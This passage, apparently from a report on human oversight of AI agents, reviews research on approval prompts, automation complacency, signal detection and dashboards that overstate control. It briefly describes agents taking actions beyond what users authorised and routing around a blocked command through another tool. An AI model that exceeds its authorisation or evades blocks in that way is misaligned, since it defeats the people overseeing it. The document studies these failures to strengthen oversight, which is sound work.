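Cutting the number of prompts makes each one more likely to deserve attention. Anthropic's engineers reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful, and a company sends only the blocked ones to a person. At those rates, the person would see about six requests instead of 1,000, and more than one in four would be harmful. They would have time to read each request and a good reason to do so. However, about one harmful action in every 2,900 actions would go through without anybody seeing it.

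Standing permission rules also reduce the number of prompts, but they can be much broader than users realise. A rule that allows any Python program to run allows almost anything, because the program can contain any command. Auto mode sets aside such broad rules for this reason. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

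Ranking requests by their consequences helps when there are still too many to read. In 2018, staff at Citigroup worked through trading alerts one after another because their software didn't rank them by value or urgency. They didn't see an alert about a rejected sale until the matching purchase had gone through, and the firm lost $2.7 million. However, a ranking works only if the system has the data it sorts by. On the day of the $444 billion basket, a system that sorted by total value would have had no value to use, so it would have needed a rule that put unknown amounts at the top.

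A prompt should also give the person information that doesn't come from the agent. For a refund, this could be a line from the payment processor showing that the customer received the same amount an hour ago. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone. Anthropic's classifier similarly sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user is well placed to correct that mistake if the prompt is worded plainly: "You asked to tidy up the code. Did you also mean to overwrite your colleagues' changes?"

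Hard blocks are the only one of these remedies that works when nobody is paying attention. They suit actions that are almost never legitimate, such as sending passwords to an outside website, and transactions far larger than normal. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve one category of such actions, so a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A block based on size also needs a low enough threshold. Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per stock was too high to stop the rest of the basket.

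*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, a difficulty that Citigroup's order system didn't have. If the refund company blocks one refund command, an agent may try to pay the customer through a different tool. The company should therefore put the block in the payment system, where it applies to every route. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. A person asked to do that a few times a week is much more likely to do it properly than one asked 200 times a day.

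## How reassuring displays affect attention

On a good day, the refund company's operator has no requests to approve. The dashboard shows twelve green marks and zero alerts from nine to five, and the operator's only job is to notice if something goes wrong. The operator can miss a problem in two ways, which look the same to an observer but have different causes and remedies.

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare, unpredictable signals, and it declines the longer a person watches. An operator who watches the green marks all morning will be worse at spotting a change at noon than at nine, even if they have nothing else to do and want to do well. Researchers have found this decline in aviation, healthcare, industrial and security work, among experts as well as beginners.

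Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate and the consequences of failure justify. A complacent operator may be fully alert but, after weeks of green marks, answer emails and glance at the dashboard only twice a day. Breaks and shorter shifts help with declining vigilance, but a rested operator who thinks the agents don't need supervision will still spend the time on other work.

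### The light that stayed green

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic evidence on complacency, from two experiments in which 40 people used a PC-based flight simulation. In one experiment, participants had to steer to keep a target centred, move fuel between tanks and watch gauges for faults, all at the same time, over four 30-minute sessions. The computer did most of the gauge-watching for them.

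*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the same three-task experiment, which had 24 participants. The pointer on one of four gauges shifted from its normal position at unpredictable moments, 16 times every ten minutes. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

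The computer's reliability stayed constant for some participants. For half of them, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught nine. For the remaining participants, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next. The computer caught about 72% of faults on average in both the constant and variable conditions, until the researchers switched it off for the last 20 minutes.

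Participants with variable automation were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed. Those with constant automation did much worse. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes and grew over the sessions. When the automation stopped altogether, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether automation with constant reliability missed two faults or seven in each ten-minute block. If people became complacent simply because they had seen the computer succeed, those who faced seven failures per block should have watched more closely. The researchers suggest that people form an opinion of a device early and don't reconsider it if the device keeps behaving the same way. That may be right, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of reliability.

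When watching the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is good evidence that participants with three tasks missed failures because the tasks competed for their attention, not because their vigilance declined. But it doesn't show that people can watch a quiet dashboard all day. In the three-task experiment, the computer left at least two faults to the participant every ten minutes, while a refund operator may wait days for one.

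This experiment is especially relevant to dashboards because the green light stayed on when participants needed to act. But the researchers gave everyone the same light, so the results can't show how many more faults people would have caught without it. Participants also had some reason to neglect the gauges. The researchers had told them to focus on steering and fuel, though they had also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. The computer also corrected any missed fault after ten seconds.

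Much of the purpose of automation is also to free attention for other tasks. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people steered better when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel, although practice reduced this kind of benefit. The same participants were supposed to note any odd behaviour in the automated task and report it afterwards. They reported half of the deviations in steering, 40% of those in gauge-watching and a quarter of those in fuel management. A company that gives its operator other work while the agents run makes the same trade-off, which may be worthwhile if the agents rarely fail or their mistakes do little harm.

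### Competing tasks, experts and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments that followed. It concludes that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

The review also covers automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence themselves. They may miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. According to the review, training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A company that responds to a missed fault by emailing staff to stay alert, or by putting a second person in front of the same dashboard, should therefore not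 expect much improvement. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central part, so reducing the operator's other work is more promising.

Aviation incidents also suggest that competing tasks draw attention away from monitoring. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to a NASA safety database between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common way crews lost track of the situation, and distraction by another task was the most common reason for it, ahead of poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation. Gawron's example is the Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami in December 1972, when the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft slowly descending. The ranking is only a rough guide, since people reporting their own mistakes may find distraction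 easier to admit than inattention.

Distraction can't fully explain poor monitoring. In another study that Gawron describes, 40 students did a similar set of tasks after filling in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those whose answers suggested a tendency to complacency were worse at both monitoring the automated system and steering. If they had only shifted their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered at least as well as the others. They also tended to get bored more easily, so some people may be badly suited to this work.

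### More automation, harder takeovers

Operators also seem to do worse after a failure if the software had been doing more of their job. A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Software can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. The degree of automation rises as the software does more of any one of these tasks or takes on the later ones.

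While the automation worked, a higher degree of it went with better performance, with a rank correlation of +0.51 on a scale from −1 to +1. When it broke down and people had to do the job by hand, a higher degree went with worse performance (−0.34). A higher degree also tended to go with a poorer grasp of what was going on (−0.29), though only five of the eleven experiments that measured this showed such an effect, and two showed the opposite.

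The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments where the more automated version chose actions and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. The correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so it is a weak basis for any general rule. If the pattern is real, it matters for AI agents, because an agent that approves and pays refund claims makes a decision that a program flagging suspicious claims would leave to the operator. Where having to take over from the automation is a serious concern, the researchers advise keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions. The refund company could do this by having the operator handle some claims each day from start to finish.

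The researchers also looked for signs that clearer displays made takeovers easier. They found none but had too few experiments to rule out an effect. A company therefore can't assume that a better dashboard will make up for an operator's lack of involvement.

Most participants were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of 18 studies for the meta-analysis was reasonable, but they doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their view seems too pessimistic about the direction of the effect, which fits what Bainbridge observed in process plants, but it is a good reason not to apply the correlations themselves to a fleet of AI agents.

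### When it makes sense to stop checking

A missed fault doesn't show that an operator was complacent, though many investigators would say it does. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling the operator complacent amounts to blaming them for failing to detect signals, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, explains that an investigator must show that the operator checked less often than was optimal, given how the system was behaving at the time. An operator who missed a fault may have looked at the right moment and not recognised what they saw.

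An operator who looks at a gauge every 20 seconds will miss half of the faults that last ten seconds. If looking more often would mean neglecting something more important, the operator is dividing their attention correctly and isn't complacent.

SKYbrary adds that the optimal rate of checking is very difficult to define in supervisory work. A simple rule shows what it depends on. Checking is worthwhile when

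chance of a fault × loss from the fault × chance that a check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of the refunds an agent proposes are faulty, each faulty refund costs the company $500, and an operator who checks a faulty refund catches the fault 40% of the time. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × $500 × 0.4 = $4. If the operator's time costs $3 per check, the net saving is $1.

Now suppose the dashboard puts a green mark beside each refund, and the operator believes that only 0.5% of the marked refunds are faulty. A check then seems worth only 0.005 × $500 × 0.4 = $1, so a rational operator stops checking. A much less convincing mark could have the same effect, because checking stops being worthwhile once the operator puts the chance of a fault below 1.5%.

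Whether the operator is right to stop checking marked refunds depends on how the software assigns the mark. If it withholds the mark from three-quarters of faulty refunds and never from sound ones, the chance of a fault in a marked refund is about 0.5%, so skipping the check saves the company money. If the mark shows only that the agent's process is running, the chance is still 2%. Each skipped check saves $3 but loses an average of $4, so an operator who skips 200 a day costs the company $200 a day. The operator is also unlikely to discover the mistake, because they have stopped looking at the refunds that would reveal it.

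By the definition above, this operator is complacent, because they check less than the real failure rate justifies. But they reasoned correctly from what the dashboard led them to believe. Retraining them would waste money if the mark stays the same.

The rule leaves out the value of what the operator learns from checking. Even when one check is worth only $1 in prevented losses, checking a few refunds at random each week can show whether the failure rate has risen.

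The objection also applies to the experimental evidence for complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how people in a flight simulation should divide their attention. The optimal strategy was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. The researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. However, these people became more efficient over time, which the researchers regard as inconsistent with complacency.

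The optimal strategy doesn't depend on reliability, even though less reliable automation leaves more faults to find, because frequent checking is worthwhile in either case if a glance takes little enough effort. In the 1992 set-up, a given ten-second period had a one in 30 chance of containing a fault missed by the more reliable automation, and about a one in nine chance with the less reliable version. Anyone who would rather make 30 glances than miss one fault should have looked every ten seconds with both.

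The model is therefore a reason to doubt the usual explanation for the poor detection. But people with constant automation still missed many of the faults they were supposed to catch, and whatever the cause, that is a problem for a company that depends on its operators to catch them.

### When a coding agent's work passes the checks

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, published in October 2026, more closely resembles the work of overseeing AI agents. Its 36 participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks missed.

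Each participant worked through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code with a visible defect for the third, in an order that varied between participants. The automatic checks passed the silent defects and failed the visible ones. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. At least one participant relied on them anyway, saying of two sets of tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

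In one task, the code had to add up each gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice the error, because the balance would be above zero. Running the example that came with the task or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

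| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop was between doing some extra checking and checking something relevant. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not realise what it meant. Most of those who missed a defect had therefore done some checking, but of the wrong thing.

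### Feeling careful and finding the defect

To interpret these results, Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and correct the fault.

Participants did extra checking in 92% of the cases with a silent defect, but fixed only 39% of the defects. A dashboard could easily record the checking rate and display it as "92% of changes reviewed", but it could not calculate the fix rate unless somebody already knew where the defects were.

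Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they left a silent defect in place. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their success in the second round.

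Participants were better at judging how thorough they had been. They rated their thoroughness an average of 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. But some people generally rate themselves higher than others do, so a manager could learn something from changes in one employee's ratings over time but very little from comparing two employees.

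Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone on fixing the defect. People who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% against 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by keystrokes would have rated these better reviewers as less active. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

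The objection about optimal checking applies to these participants too. Nothing depended on the code they handed in, and one of them said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve more effort. A quick check may therefore have been sensible. That could explain why people put in little effort, but not why they were so confident in the result. Someone who knowingly takes a shortcut should be less sure that the code meets every requirement.

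### What a visible failure does

In interviews with twelve AI users before the experiment, several said a visible mistake had made them pay attention again. For one, the mistake was an AI system citing an article that didn't exist. Another said repeated success had the opposite effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The experiment offers some support for both. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers take this as a sign that a visible failure renews attention only briefly.

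This finding is fragile because the numbers are small. The 9% figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with the share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranging from 8% to 75%, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment is not very reliable with six tasks and so few people. The counts may also be slightly off. The two groups contain 13 fixed defects, but the paper's overall figure for silent defects that followed a visible failure, 40% of 35, implies 14.

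Fading attention also doesn't explain the pattern very well. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects. If a failure raised attention temporarily, detection should have risen above 39% and then fallen back to about that level. Instead it fell to 9%. Perhaps people relax more after fixing a problem and seeing the next task go well than if nothing had gone wrong. It is at least as likely that those six people happened to do badly. Either way, a company should not count on one alarming incident to keep its operators attentive for long.

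More encouragingly, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checking equally often in both rounds, but were better at recognising the defects in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, then checked more thoroughly because there "might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the software may also account for some of the improvement. Operators at work seldom receive a list of the faults they missed, so they have less opportunity to learn from them.

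### What the experiment did not vary

Dissanayake and colleagues varied whether the code had a defect and whether the automatic checks revealed it. All participants used the same interface, and none saw a dashboard with a pause button or a statement that monitoring was complete. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about dashboards that overstate control.

The study can't show how much the passing checks reduced attention, because nobody worked without them. People who received the same defective code with no verdict might have found 60% of the defects, or they might have found 30% and taken longer. The tasks were also short, and the participants were between 19 and 35 years old. An experienced engineer responsible for a live payment system might check much more carefully, but would also have far more code to read.

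The differences between tasks are still useful to someone designing a dashboard. In the refund example, a check that finds 75% of faults is worth 0.02 × $500 × 0.75 = $7.50, and one that finds 8% is worth 80 cents. If each check costs $3, an operator who can rarely find the faults has little reason to look for them. Telling them to try harder won't change this, but helping them look in the right place could. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software should make clear what a passing check establishes and highlight the requirements that nobody has tested. They did not try this out, but it would be easy to build. In the billing task, the message "Checks passed; refunds not tested" would have shown participants where to look.

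## How claims of visibility and control affect trust

With a message such as "Checks passed; refunds not tested", people know which part still needs checking. A vendor may still hesitate to display it for fear that customers will trust the product less, but less trust would be an improvement if they had trusted it too much.

### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the refund agents to run without looking at the screen. Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. In Lee and See's terms, overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

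*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, calls the corresponding errors in behaviour misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

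A dashboard that overstates control pushes operators to rely too much on AI agents. But a company can also lose money if its operator distrusts good agents and goes back to paying every refund by hand.

Trust that is right on average can still mislead an operator. Suppose the refund agents get 99% of routine claims right but only 70% of disputed ones. An operator who gives both the same moderate trust will waste time checking routine claims and approve bad decisions on disputed ones. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust has poor resolution, because it changes little even when capability differs greatly. Trust can also be more or less specific to one function. An operator might rightly trust the dashboard's count of payments while doubting its list of agents, but a single green mark for the whole system doesn't help them separate the two.

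Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe perfectly calibrated trust as a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs. However, an operator can rely too much on a system without trusting it too much. Lee and See point out that workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance. Someone with 200 approval requests to answer may click through them while distrusting the agent completely, and becoming more sceptical won't give them more time.

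### Noticing a fault and reporting it

An operator who lets a faulty refund through may have been unable to tell it from a sound one. Or they may have had a suspicion and decided that it was too weak to act on. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make decisions from uncertain evidence, separates these possibilities. It uses the hit rate H, the share of faulty items that a person reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of sound items that they wrongly report. The ability to tell faulty items from sound ones is

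d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the willingness to report them appears in the criterion

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is zero, the person reports sound and faulty items at the same rate. A person with a higher c needs stronger evidence before reporting an item.

Suppose an operator reports 80% of faulty refunds and 10% of sound ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and c is 0.22. The company adds a banner reading "All agents monitored and under control", and the operator now reports 60% of faulty refunds and 3% of sound ones. This leaves d′ almost unchanged at 2.13 but raises c to 0.81. The operator can still tell faulty refunds from sound ones as well as before, but needs stronger evidence before reporting one.

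If the company had instead removed useful details from the screen, the operator might have reported 60% of faulty refunds and 20% of sound ones. The hit rate would be the same as with the banner, but d′ would fall to about 1.1 and c would be only 0.29. This operator would need the details restored, and taking down a banner would not help.

A higher criterion is not always a mistake. If a missed fault costs the company $500 and a false alarm costs $20, the two patterns of reporting have these costs per 1,000 refunds:

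| Operator's reporting | If 2% of refunds are faulty | If 0.5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the banner (H = 0.80, F = 0.10) | $3,960 | $2,490 |
| With the banner (H = 0.60, F = 0.03) | $4,588 | $1,597 |

If the company puts up the banner after cutting the fault rate to 0.5%, the operator's new caution about raising alarms saves almost $900. If the fault rate is still 2%, that caution costs more than $600. The operator responds the same way in both cases, so the result depends on whether the banner is true.

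Researchers need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to use this method, but they often have only the hit rate. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Real users of the same product refuse about 3% of ordinary requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate too, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which would make them poor at spotting danger and very reluctant to refuse. After 50 or more prompts, they refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. If their false-alarm rate stayed the same, their d′ fell to about 0.2, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. But tired testers may have refused fewer harmless requests as well, in which case more of the decline came from reluctance to refuse. The calculation is rough because it combines data from two groups of people and assumes that the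 evidence for faulty and sound items follows normal curves of equal width.

### A little control goes a long way

People accept automation more readily when they have some control over it, and they seem to care little about how much. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to use nine facts about each of several high-school students to predict how the students had scored on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and they earned more for accuracy. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

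The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory. Only 32% of those who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second experiment, with 816 participants online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. In that experiment, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust them by up to two percentiles, and 71% when the limit was either five or 10.

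An adjustment of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, yet allowing people to make one won over nearly as many of them as allowing an adjustment of ten. If operators judge pause buttons the same way, a button that stops very little could earn a vendor most of the customer confidence that an effective one would.

Control also seemed to improve people's opinion of the model. In a third experiment with 818 participants, only some could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round. When everyone chose a method for the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of the others. Part of this gap may instead have arisen because participants without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not been reminded how inaccurate their own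 judgment was.

These experiments are evidence about overcoming disuse. The model forecast better than most participants, so those who used it made smaller errors and earned more. The researchers sensibly advise managers to offer staff limited control over a good algorithm. Participants knew exactly how far they could adjust the model, so nobody had overstated their control. They were also deciding whether to adopt a forecast, not monitoring a system for failures. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a bad system, though it is a reasonable guess that the same preference would lead people to accept one.

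### Settings that did nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online study to examine how people respond to settings for a social media feed, including fake ones. Participants were more satisfied with their feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. When a setting did not do what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if it worked at random. An operator who reacts this way to a faulty pause button will assume they pressed it wrongly and may never report the fault.

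*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker effect from a larger experiment, in which 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical-looking slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. The largest average difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, whereas the earlier study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

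One explanation is that the fake slider in the earlier study was useful, because participants saw only ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones. Participants in the 2025 study could scroll instead. Most of them also ignored the slider. Of the 226 who had the fake version, 64 used it, and using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

Operators may go months without pressing an emergency stop button, so people who have a control but don't use it are more relevant here than those who do. In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, participants who had a slider but left it alone felt more in control than those without one, though they were no more satisfied. The main experiment showed no such effect, so it remains uncertain whether an unused control is reassuring.

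People also probably don't feel in control just because they have something to press. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) used 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test the popular idea that people feel luckier when they can choose between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

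The small effect that Hsu and colleagues found counts against the idea that any button will fool an operator. They think that expectations best explain the effect. However, a dashboard does more than offer a choice, because it also labels its buttons, and a label such as "Stop all agents" creates a strong expectation. Hsu and colleagues also describe a case in which a displayed claim changed what people did. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of the real ones. Users who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start and continue a conversation as those who saw a low one.

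Using a feed or a dating site differs greatly from supervising AI agents. Satisfaction with a feed is a matter of taste, and participants had no faults to catch and nothing to lose. An operator has to press a stop button to find out for certain whether it works.

### Control over one step

Real control over one part of a process may distract people from parts they can't control. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested this with personal information in *Misplaced Confidences*. Someone who posts a photograph online controls whether it is released but not how other people use it afterwards, and that later use causes most of the harm.

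In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for profiles on a planned campus website. The researchers told one group that they would publish every profile, and the other that they would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk, yet they answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers attributed this to random selection taking away people's feeling of control over publication.

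Another possible explanation is that students put less effort into a profile that nobody may see. To check this, the researchers compared how much the two groups wrote in answer to open questions about their courses, and found no significant difference. A second experiment, with 200 students, confirmed that people felt less in control when publication was uncertain. It also varied whether teaching staff could see the profiles. Staff access mattered less to students who were certain their profiles would be published, perhaps because feeling in control drew their attention away from who would see them.

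In the third experiment, researchers gave people more control instead of less. They asked 134 participants about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some could avoid having an answer published only by leaving the question blank, while others could tick a box to allow publication. People with the box revealed more. In one group, the researchers also asked for permission to publish each person's sex, age and country of birth, and everyone in that group agreed, even though these details make it much easier to identify someone.

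Of the studies on control, the one by Brandimarte and colleagues is closest to the problem with dashboards, because people took greater risks when they felt in control. The refund company's operator might similarly let agents issue larger payments because the dashboard has a working pause button, without asking whether anyone can recover money already sent. The comparison is limited because the company could count its losses from refunds, whereas the study couldn't show that anyone revealed too much. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much people should disclose.

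### What a name suggests

Drivers of partly automated cars have a job similar to an operator's, since they must watch a system that steers and brakes, and take over when it fails. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an industry-funded US group, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems. It told them the systems' names but not the brands or anything else, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*. Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random.

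IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four systems. Six percent thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, according to Autoblog (2019). Only 27% thought hands-off driving was acceptable with Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for it. People who judge the systems by their names would therefore trust Autopilot too much and Super Cruise too little.

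The survey is good evidence that people judge a system's safety by its name. It is weaker evidence that the word "Autopilot" alone caused the difference, because many drivers had presumably heard of Tesla's system in the news. The survey also measured opinions about cars that most participants had never driven.

In a later IIHS study of 600 regular users, 53% of those with Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, according to Carrier Management. Super Cruise ranked highest even though its name had suggested little to the general public. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners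 were men, so differences between the buyers may also explain part of the result.

Giving a dashboard a modest label would probably achieve little if the screen were still full of green marks, just as a company would probably achieve little by replacing an alarming product name but keeping the same commercials.

### When people can see how a model works

Designers often try to improve trust by showing people more of how a system works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment. All participants who had a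 model saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

The last apartment, chosen to make the model err, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result. Those who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they didn't use that understanding to catch the mistake.

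On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions in the first experiment, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not in the second. These results don't support the conclusion that seeing the formula made people trust the model too much. The researchers think the extra detail overwhelmed people, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. In signal detection terms, that would be a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion, though the experiments did not measure the two separately.

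The researchers changed the display while keeping the predictions the same, then measured whether people corrected an error, which is close to the design a study of dashboards would need. The experiments show that a truthful display can make oversight worse, which should worry any company that plans to solve its problems by putting more on the screen. But because the formula on the screen was accurate, they don't show what a false claim of visibility would do.

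### Pointing to the doubtful cases

In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a short text that pointed out apartments with unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Both changes directed people's attention to the apartment itself. Similarly, an operator could look at a customer's claim and decide what to pay before seeing the agent's decision, at least for a few claims a day.

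A warning about particular cases can be far more useful than an accurate average. Suppose an agent handles 90% of claims correctly, and its operator has time to check one claim in five. If the dashboard shows only "90% accurate", the operator has to pick claims at random and sees 20% of the faulty decisions. Now suppose the software can sort the claims into a clear group, with 80% of the claims and 98% accuracy, and a doubtful group, with the other 20% and 58% accuracy. The average is still 90%, but the doubtful group contains 84% of the faulty decisions. An operator who checks only that group will see more than four times as many faults in the same time.

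The operator may stop checking claims labeled clear. If a change in the company's refund policy makes the agent wrong about many of these claims, an operator who relies on the labels is likely to miss the new errors. Checking a few clear claims at random would show whether the label is still reliable.

Real control can also keep people involved. Some partly automated cars let the driver steer a little without switching the system off. In a survey of 1,260 owners, most believed their car worked this way, whether or not it did, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. But owners whose cars did allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in conditions most people would find stressful.

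Most owners in both groups believed they could share the steering, so that belief probably doesn't explain the difference. An IIHS researcher suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene if they have to switch the system back on each time. Operators would be similarly reluctant to press a pause button if they then had to restart twelve agents by hand. However, the owners chose their own cars, and the survey measured only what they said they would do.

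### Changing only the dashboard's claim

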